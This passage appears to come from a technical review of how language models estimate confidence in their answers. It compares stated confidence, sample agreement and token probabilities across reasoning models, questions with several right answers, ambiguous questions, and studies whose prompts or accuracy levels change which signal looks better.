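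Combining the two signals can also fail when one is much weaker. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* averaged stated confidence with agreement among three extra samples. For DeepSeek, the AUROC was 0.956 for stated confidence, 0.765 for agreement and 0.973 for the average. For Claude Sonnet 5, the corresponding values were 0.937, 0.790 and 0.926, so the average was worse than stated confidence alone. The models gave only nine and eight wrong answers, respectively, so neither change is statistically reliable. But an equal average gives the weaker signal as much influence as the stronger one, which fitted weights would avoid.

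No choice of weights helps when both signals favor the same wrong answer. If a model gives that answer in every sample and states 95% each time, the score is 1 with Avg-Conf and 0.95 with the Top Weighted Score. Clustered Self-Assessment would offer the model only that answer and "None of the above", so the right answer would not be listed.

Chen and Mueller expected self-assessment to catch some of these errors, because a model that reconsiders its answer may notice a flaw. This can work only if the self-assessment uses information that the samples don't already reflect. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) likewise treats a model's check of its own answer as useful only if it adds to what the output probabilities already show. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, which suggests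 that the check often adds little.

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan and colleagues tested four types of error detection on fully repeated errors, and all four performed poorly. Different models often make different repeated errors, so the researchers added evidence from a second model's internal activations. This improved detection considerably in all three model families they tested.

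## How much does combining them gain in reasoning models?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning on problems, mostly in mathematics, whose answers software can check. The leading commercial models are now reasoning models, but much of the evidence for hybrid scores comes from GPT-3.5 and other models that reason briefly or not at all.

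Del and colleagues give several reasons why that evidence may not carry over to reasoning models. Within one chain of thought, a reasoning model may try several candidate answers and discard most of them. A single response could already reflect uncertainty that shows up in an older model only as disagreement between samples. If the model also bases its stated confidence on the candidates it tried, the two signals might contain much of the same information. Extra samples also take more compute because each one needs a new chain of thought, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per response.

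### Two samples against eight

The experiments used three open models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's larger R1. The 17 tasks covered mathematics, science (including health, economics and engineering) and the humanities (including law, business and psychology). Most tasks used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

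Each model answered every question ten times and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 each time. To measure how well a score works with K samples, the researchers drew K of the ten responses at random for every question, computed the AUROC, and averaged it over many draws. They computed each score for the most common answer among the K samples, breaking ties at random. The agreement score was that answer's share of the K samples, and the stated confidence was the average confidence across the samples that gave it. The combined score was the unweighted average of the two.

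If two samples both answer A, with confidences of 90 and 80, the combined score is (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925. If the second sample answers B instead and A wins the tie, A scores (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70.

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

| Area | Stated: 1 sample | Stated: 2 | Stated: 8 | Agreement: 2 | Agreement: 8 | Combined: 2 | Combined: 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
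| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.814 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.783 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, the combined score with two samples ranked answers better than either stated confidence or agreement alone with eight. Averaging two stated confidences instead of using one raised the AUROC by only about 0.02. Adding the agreement between the same two responses raised it by a further 0.108 in mathematics, 0.044 in science and 0.045 in the humanities, so comparing responses still helps when a model uses a long chain of thought.

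Agreement alone does poorly with two samples partly because it can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie. In the combined score, stated confidence breaks those ties. It rarely changes the ranking otherwise, because an answer that only one of the two samples gave needs a stated confidence more than 0.5 higher to outrank an answer that both samples gave.

Del and colleagues also measured how similarly the two signals ranked the answers. The correlation was lowest in mathematics and with few samples, where combining the signals also helped most. They conclude that the signals hold different information at first and converge as samples accumulate. Noise may explain part of the low correlation with few samples, since agreement between two samples is a very rough estimate and random error weakens any correlation.

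### Exceptions to the averages

The averages hide some large differences between tasks.

| Task | Stated: 1 sample | Stated: 8 | Agreement: 8 | Combined: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 0.787 | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.687 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.777 |
| AIME | 0.664 | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Law | 0.574 | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
| Physics | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
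| Engineering | 0.792 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 |

On law and AIME, agreement beat stated confidence with two or more samples, and with eight it slightly beat the two-sample combined score. The models answered only about 47% of the law questions correctly, and their stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. On physics and engineering, agreement narrowly beat stated confidence only with eight samples.

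AIME has a large effect on the mathematics results. It has only 60 problems but makes up a third of the average, and gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right, so its AUROC depends on just two or three wrong answers. Without AIME, the gain in mathematics from one stated confidence to the two-sample combined score falls from 0.129 to 0.079, not far above the 0.064 in the other two areas. On the other two mathematics tests, the two-sample combined score beat eight stated confidences by only 0.006 and 0.002. The advantage of combining is better established in science and the humanities, where the two-sample combined score beat each signal alone with eight samples on 12 of the 14 tasks.

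### Weights and prompts

The choice of equal weights hardly affects the AUROC. When Del and colleagues varied the weight on agreement from 0 to 1, the AUROC stayed almost the same except near the two ends, where one of the signals drops out. With two samples, part of the explanation is that most weights produce similar rankings. If agreement has a weight of 0.3, an answer from a split pair needs a stated confidence at least 0.21 higher to overtake an agreed answer, and if the weight is above two-thirds, it can never overtake.

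The wording of the confidence request matters more. The main experiment told the model to treat its answer as fixed and pay attention to its doubt and hesitation. In a comparison of six methods, this prompt gave an AUROC of 0.694 in mathematics, and simply asking for a number gave 0.732. Part of the gain from combining in mathematics may therefore come from starting with a weak prompt.

Three of the six methods had the model reread and judge its finished chain of thought in a second pass. The best of them reached 0.738 in mathematics. Such a pass can take about as much compute as drawing a second sample, which brought the combined score to 0.842.

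Del and colleagues had the models state their confidence in only one answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a Top-K list would complement agreement equally well. They also used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and measured only ranking, not calibration.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports calibration results for one part of the score, averaging stated confidence. The researchers used a reasoning model they had trained to state better confidence scores. Averaging over eight responses with the same answer, instead of using one, lowered the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.076, while the ECE stayed near 0.035. The improvement therefore probably came from separating right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

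### Does longer reasoning improve the signals?

Reasoning models seem to state their confidence more accurately than other models do. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that they were better calibrated than other models given the same instructions, even on trivia questions. Reasoning does little for accuracy on those questions, so better answers couldn't explain the better calibration. According to *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), reinforcement learning on one subject, such as mathematics, can improve calibration on another, such as science. The benefit was less consistent on factual questions, where small models trained only to imitate reasoning were often worse calibrated than ordinary chat models.

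More reasoning by the same model can instead make it more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) measured ECE on questions that models got wrong at every reasoning depth. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. It rose with depth, by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for Claude between the low and high settings. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) also reports growing overconfidence with longer reasoning, on statements about climate science and health. That study compared the models' confidence with human experts' confidence rather than checking answers against a key.

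One possible cause, proposed in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), is that a longer chain of thought becomes more consistent with itself, so the model reports higher confidence even though the reasoning may have started from a mistake.

Longer reasoning also makes agreement less informative. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with equal token budgets. In mathematics, physics and psychology, agreement was much less informative at high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong signal. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers match each other more often. On questions without fixed options, turning on reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it.

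In reasoning models, confidence has also done little to help choose among answers to the same question. Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence didn't recover the accuracy that ordinary voting misses, and a learned combination of six signals gained nothing on new subjects. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, which used 16 responses to each trivia question, an ordinary vote was right on 78.6% of questions and a confidence-weighted vote on 79.1%, though at least one response was right on 87.2%.

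### Why stated confidence sticks to a few values

Combining stated confidence with agreement can help only if stated confidence varies. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses to each of a set of mathematics problems from three small open models, including Qwen3-8B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered on the same few high values as right ones. The researchers use "confidence prior" to mean this distribution of stated confidence before any calibration training.

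Reinforcement learning can reward a model for accurate confidence, but the model learns only from the values it tries. Suppose it is right 30% of the time on some type of question, and states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 1%. The expected squared error is 0.63 when it states 0.95 and only 0.21 when it states 0.30. But because the model rarely states 0.30, the training signal favoring that value is about 25 times weaker than if it stated both values equally often.

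After such training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The researchers therefore added a step, CalibSFT, before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per problem and set each response's target confidence to the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the response's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.6, so right responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value, so it practices using the whole confidence scale. It learns the confidence targets from all the responses but the reasoning only from the correct ones.

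The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of general reasoning and knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics: AUROC | ECE | Other tests: AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Reinforcement learning alone improved the ranking considerably, so the narrow prior limits what a model learns but doesn't prevent learning. CalibSFT helped further, especially with calibration. Both steps need problems with known answers and access to the model's weights.

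Wang, Luo and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean the average confidence stated with the majority answer, rather than that answer's share of the votes. In mathematics, this averaging raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.854 for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone, and from 0.863 to 0.876 for the model trained with both steps. They didn't test whether adding the vote share would help a model trained this way.

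### Predicting agreement from a single response

Even a second sample may take too much time or compute, for example on a phone. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation*, sample repeatedly in advance and train a small predictor on the results. The predictor then estimates how often other samples would agree with a given response. The training questions don't need known answers.

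The first version of the method drew 100 responses per training question. A revised version, retitled *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, needs as few as two. It has three steps:

1. For 200 questions, the model gives several responses each. The predictor learns to estimate agreement from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question and response.
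2. For another 200 questions, the model gives two responses each. A curve fitted to these pairs converts the predictor's scores into observed rates of agreement.
3. For a new question, the model responds once, and the predictor and curve give the confidence.

Two responses per question are enough because the method pools many questions with similar scores. A single pair is weak evidence about its own question, but the share of pairs that agree across the pool is a good estimate of the agreement rate.

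Zollo and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions, all with free-form answers. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset. The predictor in the third row used five responses per question in the first step.

| Method | Responses per new question | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 1 | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
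| Stated confidence, requested separately | 2 | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Predicted agreement | 1 | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Measured agreement | 100 | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Predicted agreement was about as well calibrated as agreement measured with 100 samples, but it was much worse at ranking answers. Its improvement in AUROC over token probabilities was less than a third as large as that of measured agreement. The predictor could therefore serve someone who needs a realistic probability, but real samples would be much more useful for deciding which answers to check.

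The method also works when a model returns only text. With embeddings from a small separate model, the ECE was 0.083 and the AUROC 0.705. Calibration got worse on questions from a different dataset or in different languages from the training questions. In those tests, the version trained with two responses per question had an average ECE of 0.110, still better than the 0.175 for token probabilities.

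The predictor learns to estimate agreement, not correctness, so even an accurate one will give high confidence to errors that the model repeats.

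## What if a question has more than one right answer?

Most of the corrections described so far assume that only one candidate answer can be right, so any weight on an alternative counts against the target. When the alternatives are also right, these corrections can make confidence in a correct answer too low.

Suppose a user asks for one country that shares a land border with Belgium. France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands are all correct answers. A model that knows all four and picks among them evenly gives each in about a quarter of its samples, so its self-consistency confidence in "France" is about 0.25, even though every sample is right. A model that guesses evenly among four options on a question with a single right answer also has a confidence of about 0.25 in each, but only about a quarter of its samples are right.

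This harms ranking as well as calibration. If 60% of the model's samples for another question give the same wrong answer, that answer scores 0.6 and ranks above "France".

### Fixed totals make the same mistake

If a Top-K prompt requires the probabilities to total 1, the model can't show that all four of Belgium's neighbors are right answers. At best it can give each country 0.25, although each should get nearly 1. Dividing separate scores by their total has the same effect. If each country has a P(True) of 0.98, the total is 3.92 and each normalized score is 0.25. A total near 4 is correct for this question, but on the exam questions of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a total far above 1 was a sign of inflated scores.

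DINCO's contradiction weights offer some protection, because "Germany" doesn't contradict "France" as an answer to this question and should get a weight near zero. But this depends on the entailment model giving the pair a low contradiction score. Even then, DINCO averages the result with self-consistency confidence, so "France" would end up at about (0.98 + 0.25)/2 = 0.62.

Another solution is to ask the model for all the correct answers. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) did this with GPT-4 on exam questions that had several correct options, and scored each option by the share of responses that included it. If three responses are "AB", "B" and "AC", and a fourth has no valid option, A and B score 0.5, C scores 0.25 and D scores 0. The scores don't have to total 1, so if a model listed all four of Belgium's neighbors in every response, each would score 1.

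In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) tested models on 2,042 questions that ask for every right answer, and found that agreement among five responses still predicted correctness reliably. That fits the Belgium example, since a model that can produce the whole list will usually give the same list each time. Agreement is less reliable when the model must choose one of several right answers.

### A test with one to six right answers

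*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, administrative regions, mathematics, rivers and languages. Each subject has 500 questions with one right answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

Outside mathematics, the facts came from Wikidata, a public database. The researchers kept well-known subjects, removed broken records, and had ten experts correct errors and fill gaps. Gaps matter because a correct answer missing from the answer key would be marked wrong.

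The questions in each subject share one template. For example, a question might ask for one person who received a certain award between two given years, and a wider range of years allows more right answers. For rivers and languages, the researchers instead named up to three in one question, such as by asking for a country that any of three rivers flows through. As the number of right answers grows, the wording therefore stays nearly the same, but the questions get easier.

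The researchers compared 15 methods on nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. They sampled 20 answers per question to measure agreement. For self-assessment, they used a second prompt to have the model either judge its finished answer true or false or rate it with a number. They tried both forms with and without a list of other candidate answers in the prompt.

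The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's average confidence for each number of right answers, then the AUROC on single-answer questions and on all questions combined.

| Method | 1 right | 2 right | 4 right | 6 right | AUROC, single-answer | AUROC, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.513 | 0.489 | 0.402 | 0.359 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Agreement weighted by stated confidence | 0.503 | 0.479 | 0.405 | 0.364 | 0.797 | 0.738 |
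| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.730 | 0.710 | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| One stated number | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.923 | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Top-K | 0.819 | 0.739 | 0.621 | 0.569 | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| P(True) | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| P(True), with candidates | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.878 | 0.760 | 0.711 |
| Self-assessed number | 0.636 | 0.609 | 0.561 | 0.544 | 0.665 | 0.639 |
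| Self-assessed number, with candidates | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.665 | 0.661 |
| *Accuracy* | *0.480* | *0.554* | *0.599* | *0.617* | | |

Accuracy rose with the number of right answers, while nearly every confidence score fell. Agreement was 0.03 above accuracy on questions with one right answer and 0.26 below it on questions with six.

Top-K confidence fell the most, by 0.25. The model apparently divided its confidence among compatible answers, even though the prompt didn't require the probabilities to total 1. Its average confidence was closer to its accuracy with six right answers than with one, but only because this drop offset its usual overconfidence. On the full mix of questions, Top-K confidence ranked answers no better than chance.

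Token probabilities fall for much the same reason that agreement does. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that if a model divides its probability evenly among N right answers, each gets only 1/N. The split can start with the first token. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model asked to name one winner may divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick".

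P(True) fell much less, because judging whether Perl won the prize doesn't require choosing between him and Reines. It hardly changed when the prompt included the candidate answers. However, it was far above accuracy throughout, and it ranked answers less well than agreement did. Including the candidates didn't always help, either. For Qwen2.5-32B, it lowered the AUROC of P(True) across all questions from 0.770 to 0.748.

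Larger models were affected more. When the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 0.154 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.056 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and by 0.175 for GPT-4o and 0.036 for GPT-4o-mini. Wang, Ni and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the right answers and so alternate among more of them. GPT-4o's agreement was indeed lower on questions where it gave more distinct answers, but that is almost true by definition and doesn't show that the answers reflect knowledge.

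### Adding up the probabilities

A proposed correction, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), adds up the token probabilities of all 20 sampled responses. The full version first groups responses by meaning and discards improbable groups, but these steps made almost no difference.

SCA deliberately doesn't divide by the total. When the researchers did divide and then added up all the groups, every question scored exactly 1. The scores therefore couldn't indicate whether the answers as a whole deserved trust, and the AUROC was 0.5. The same happened when they added up each group's share of the samples.

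For Llama 3.1 70B, SCA had an AUROC of 0.767 across all questions, compared with 0.753 for agreement. On five of the six models where the comparison was possible, SCA's AUROC was 0.008 to 0.017 higher than that of the best existing method. On Qwen2.5-32B, it was lower than P(True)'s, at 0.738 compared with 0.770.

The gains are small because SCA removes only part of the penalty for having several right answers. If a model gives each of Belgium's four neighbors with a probability of 0.25, the probabilities of 20 responses add up to 20 × 0.25 = 5. If it always gives the same answer, they add up to 20, so the first total is a quarter of the second, the same ratio as for agreement.

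SCA does better than agreement when the other answers differ in how concentrated they are. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.4 on two questions, so its expected agreement is 0.4 on both. On the first question, two other answers have 0.3 each, and the expected sum is 20 × (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 6.8. On the second, 60 other answers have 0.01 each, and the expected sum is only about 3.3. Probability concentrated on a few answers is more typical of knowledge than of guessing, but a model that split its probability the same way among three wrong answers would also get 6.8.

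SCA also requires token probabilities. Its sums can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities of being right. It gives one score to the whole question, so a wrong answer among several right ones gets the same score as the right ones.

### Several right answers, ambiguity or ignorance?

Samples can disagree for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
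|---|---|---|
| Several right answers | Name a country that borders Belgium | Give any of them with confidence |
| Ambiguous question | When did *The Office* end? (The British and American series ended in different years) | Ask which one the user means |
| Ignorance | A clear question whose answer the model doesn't know | Look it up or decline to answer |

No formula based only on how often each answer appears can always distinguish a question with several right answers from one with a single right answer that the model is unsure of. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They compare the model's distribution over answers with the true distribution, which can include several right answers. A model that spreads its answers evenly over four options produces the same samples whether all four are equally valid or only one is, but it matches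 the true distribution perfectly in the first case and is badly wrong in the second.

In their experiments, existing methods did little better than chance on questions with several valid answers. But their standard was stricter than correctness, because it required matching the true distribution of answers, which they estimated from how often facts appear together in text. For a princess in *Frozen*, that distribution gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that always answered "Anna" would be far from it, yet a user who wanted one princess would never get a wrong answer. For predicting only whether an answer is right, agreement is still somewhat useful, with an AUROC of 0.753 on the mixed questions.

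A model may also answer an ambiguous question the same way every time, leaving no disagreement to detect. Goloburda and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any of several, and an ambiguous one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. They tested 16 methods on five models, none of them reasoning models. Questions with several right answers made the models look too uncertain, but ambiguous ones made them look too confident because the models usually settled on one interpretation and almost never asked for clarification.

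Deciding which answers to reject was harder when questions had several right answers, and when single-answer and ambiguous questions were mixed. The researchers measured this with a score that is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions, 0.429 on questions with several right answers, and 0.444 on the mixed set. Stated confidence scored 0.611, 0.262 and 0.422, respectively.

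### Checks that can tell them apart

Two extra checks could show whether a model's answers disagree because the question is ambiguous, because it has several right answers, or because the model is guessing. The first is to clarify the question and sample again. If the disagreement disappears, ambiguity was the cause. If it remains, the second check is to ask several times for all the right answers. The lists should vary if the model is guessing but stay the same if it knows the answers, such as Belgium's four neighbors. These studies support parts of this procedure but don't test it as a whole.

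In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) tested the first check. They drew ten responses per question from Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, and had a second model attribute the disagreements to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. When the question was who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, for instance, some responses named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. Clarifying the questions greatly reduced disagreement that the second model had attributed to ambiguity, but had little effect on disagreement it had attributed to missing knowledge. There was no label for questions with several right answers, however, so the Belgium question would have been misclassified.

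Sampled answers can agree even when a question is ambiguous, so it makes sense to check for ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) has a model list possible meanings of a question, merges equivalent ones, and measures how widely the rest spread, without answering any of them. This detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that also answered each version. It takes much less computation but is still a weak detector. It can also flag ambiguity that doesn't change the answer. For example, "the tallest building in the world" may be the same building whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor.

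People with access to a model's internals can also fine-tune how it represents ambiguity. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, found activation patterns that differ between ambiguous sentences and clear rewrites of them. Fine-tuning that mostly confined changes to those patterns greatly improved calibration. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that accounting for ambiguity helped predict errors, even on unambiguous questions.

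For the second check, having the model judge each answer in its own prompt is a shortcut that can mislead. The model may accept France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands because all four are right, or because it is suggestible, as when GPT-4.1 stated high confidence in all ten possible lengths of the mufti's term. Asking for the full list avoids suggesting any answer to the model, but it can't expose a firm misconception. A model that believes Denmark borders Belgium may include Denmark in every list.

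## Why do studies disagree about which signal is better?

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement among samples, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement was better at both calibration and ranking. Both results can be right, because the studies compared different versions of the two signals on different questions.

Tian and colleagues asked for short factual answers and measured agreement as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer. For gpt-3.5-turbo, this share had an ECE of 0.140 on TriviaQA, 0.256 on SciQ and 0.451 on TruthfulQA. A single stated probability had an ECE 0.02 to 0.07 lower on all three datasets, and a list of four guesses lowered it further. Xiong and colleagues mostly used reasoning questions, had the model work step by step, and compared agreement among five responses with the confidence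 stated in one response.

The Top-K results in the second study are closer to those in the first. A single Top-K response had a slightly lower average ECE than agreement, and without the GSM8K math problems the averages are 0.173 for Top-K and 0.218 for agreement. Top-K was therefore better calibrated in both studies, at least on questions other than math. Agreement ranked answers better in the second study, but in the first the result depended on the model. By AUC, the sampled share beat a single stated probability on all three datasets for Claude 1 and lost on all three for Claude 2.

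The number of calls to the model also matters. When Del and colleagues tested reasoning models, agreement among eight samples ranked answers better on average than one stated confidence, but worse than the average of eight stated confidences. Studies can therefore reach different conclusions from the same data, depending on whether they use one stated confidence or average eight.

Even on the same questions, which signal does better can depend on the measure. Ding compared the signals on 50 GPQA questions using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a rank correlation with correctness of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for the average of ten stated ratings. But stated confidence had the better AURC, 0.30 compared with 0.44, where lower is better. Neither difference is reliable with so few questions.

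AUROC and AURC can disagree because AURC gives the most weight to the answers with the highest confidence. Suppose one signal orders six answers, from most to least confident, as right, right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right. Another orders them as wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong. Both have an AUROC of 0.667, but the first has an AURC of 0.32 and the second has an AURC of 0.50. The second signal's AURC is higher because its top answer is wrong, and that answer counts in every error rate that AURC averages.

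### The prompt can change the winner

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much such comparisons depend on how researchers measure confidence. They compared stated confidence with token probabilities instead of agreement among sampled answers. But sampling draws answers according to token probabilities, so a prompt that changes those probabilities should also change agreement.

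Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, which gave 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model wrote a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. When Kim and Kang computed the answer's token probability, they changed only the text before the answer and kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed. For answers with several tokens, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

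| Text in front of the answer | Average token probability | AUROC: token probability | AUROC: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better in the first row, and token probability does in the other two. Token probability's AUROC rose between the first and last rows in all 20 combinations. The better signal changed in 13 of them, and the confidence intervals supported the change in eight of those. Most of the rise came from the instruction to answer briefly. Adding the request for a probability barely affected the ranking, so it isn't enough for a study to report that its baseline prompt didn't ask for confidence.

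The grading method also had an effect. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, the difference in ECE between the two signals changed by an average of 0.181 with the question alone, but by only 0.005 with the full prompt.

Kim and Kang also reviewed twelve published studies, which contained fifteen comparisons of stated confidence with a signal based on probabilities or samples. In nine comparisons, that signal came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and in the other six it came from a prompt that did. Tian and colleagues are in the first group and Xiong and colleagues are in the second. For four of the fifteen comparisons, Kim and Kang had to infer the prompt from the description of the method.

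### Accuracy affects calibration scores

A calibration score depends on the model's accuracy as well as its confidence. Suppose two models state a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Their ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.41. In general, if the confidence is always q and the accuracy is a, the ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q).

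Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, measured how often this matters when researchers compare models. They used eight pairs of open models on five datasets. Each pair consisted of a larger and a smaller model, or of one model with more and less reasoning. The more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 between the gaps in accuracy and in ECE. The researchers then controlled for accuracy in three ways:

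- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of the total.
- They reweighted the answers of the more accurate model. To match 80% accuracy to 50%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each wrong one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the example above, both models then have an ECE of 0.4.
- They had both models score the same candidate answers, one written by each model.

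The researchers ran these checks on 120 comparisons across stated confidence, P(True) and self-consistency. The model with the lower ECE kept its lead in all three checks in only 28% of the comparisons. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points. Some of the calibration advantage of larger models and of reasoning therefore comes from making fewer mistakes.

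Controlling for accuracy answers a narrower question than most users have. Someone who relies on a model's own answers is better off with a model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 than with one that is right only 50% of the time at that confidence, whatever the reason for the difference. Reweighting also assumes that a model's confidence in its right and wrong answers would stay the same if its accuracy changed.

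Suppose one signal from a model is always 0.9 and another is always 0.6. On a test where 85% of the answers are right, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.25. On a harder test where 55% are right, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.05. A study with easy questions and a study with hard ones can therefore disagree about which signal is better calibrated, even if the signals behave the same way in both.

Accuracy can also differ between signals within a study if each method generates its own answers. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods using the small open model Llama 3.2 3B. The hybrid method in the table multiplies an uncertainty score based on token probabilities by the average dissimilarity between the answer and ten other samples.

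| Dataset | Accuracy, by method | Lowest ECE | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.77 to 0.79 | Stated confidence weighted by agreement, 0.146 | Hybrid, 0.687 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a passage) | 0.83 to 0.89 | Hybrid, 0.062 | Hybrid, 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.50 to 0.61 | Agreement, 0.134 | Token probability and hybrid, 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.65 to 0.78 | Hybrid, 0.081 | Token probability, 0.838 |

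No method was best in every test, but the comparison was uneven. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers scored by token probability were right, compared with 50% of those with a single stated confidence. The hybrid used ten extra samples, while agreement used only five and wasn't tested on BoolQ or GSM8K. The researchers also rescaled the hybrid and token probability scores using their range in the test set, so an answer's confidence depends on the other questions in the test.

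Some of the calibration figures can't be right as published. On GSM8K, stated confidence weighted by agreement averaged 47%, while accuracy was between 75% and 78%. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is at least 0.28 here, but the published values are 0.129 and 0.145.

### Tied scores can reverse a ranking

With four samples, the most common answer can have a self-consistency confidence of only 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Stated confidence also takes few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the reviews.

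Ties matter when a study uses an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as a system rejects more of its least confident answers. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects everything. A larger area under the curve is better. A threshold can't separate tied answers, so the curve has gaps. Linear interpolation fills each gap with a straight line, as if accuracy rose gradually. Stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy at its previous level until the system has rejected the whole tied group.

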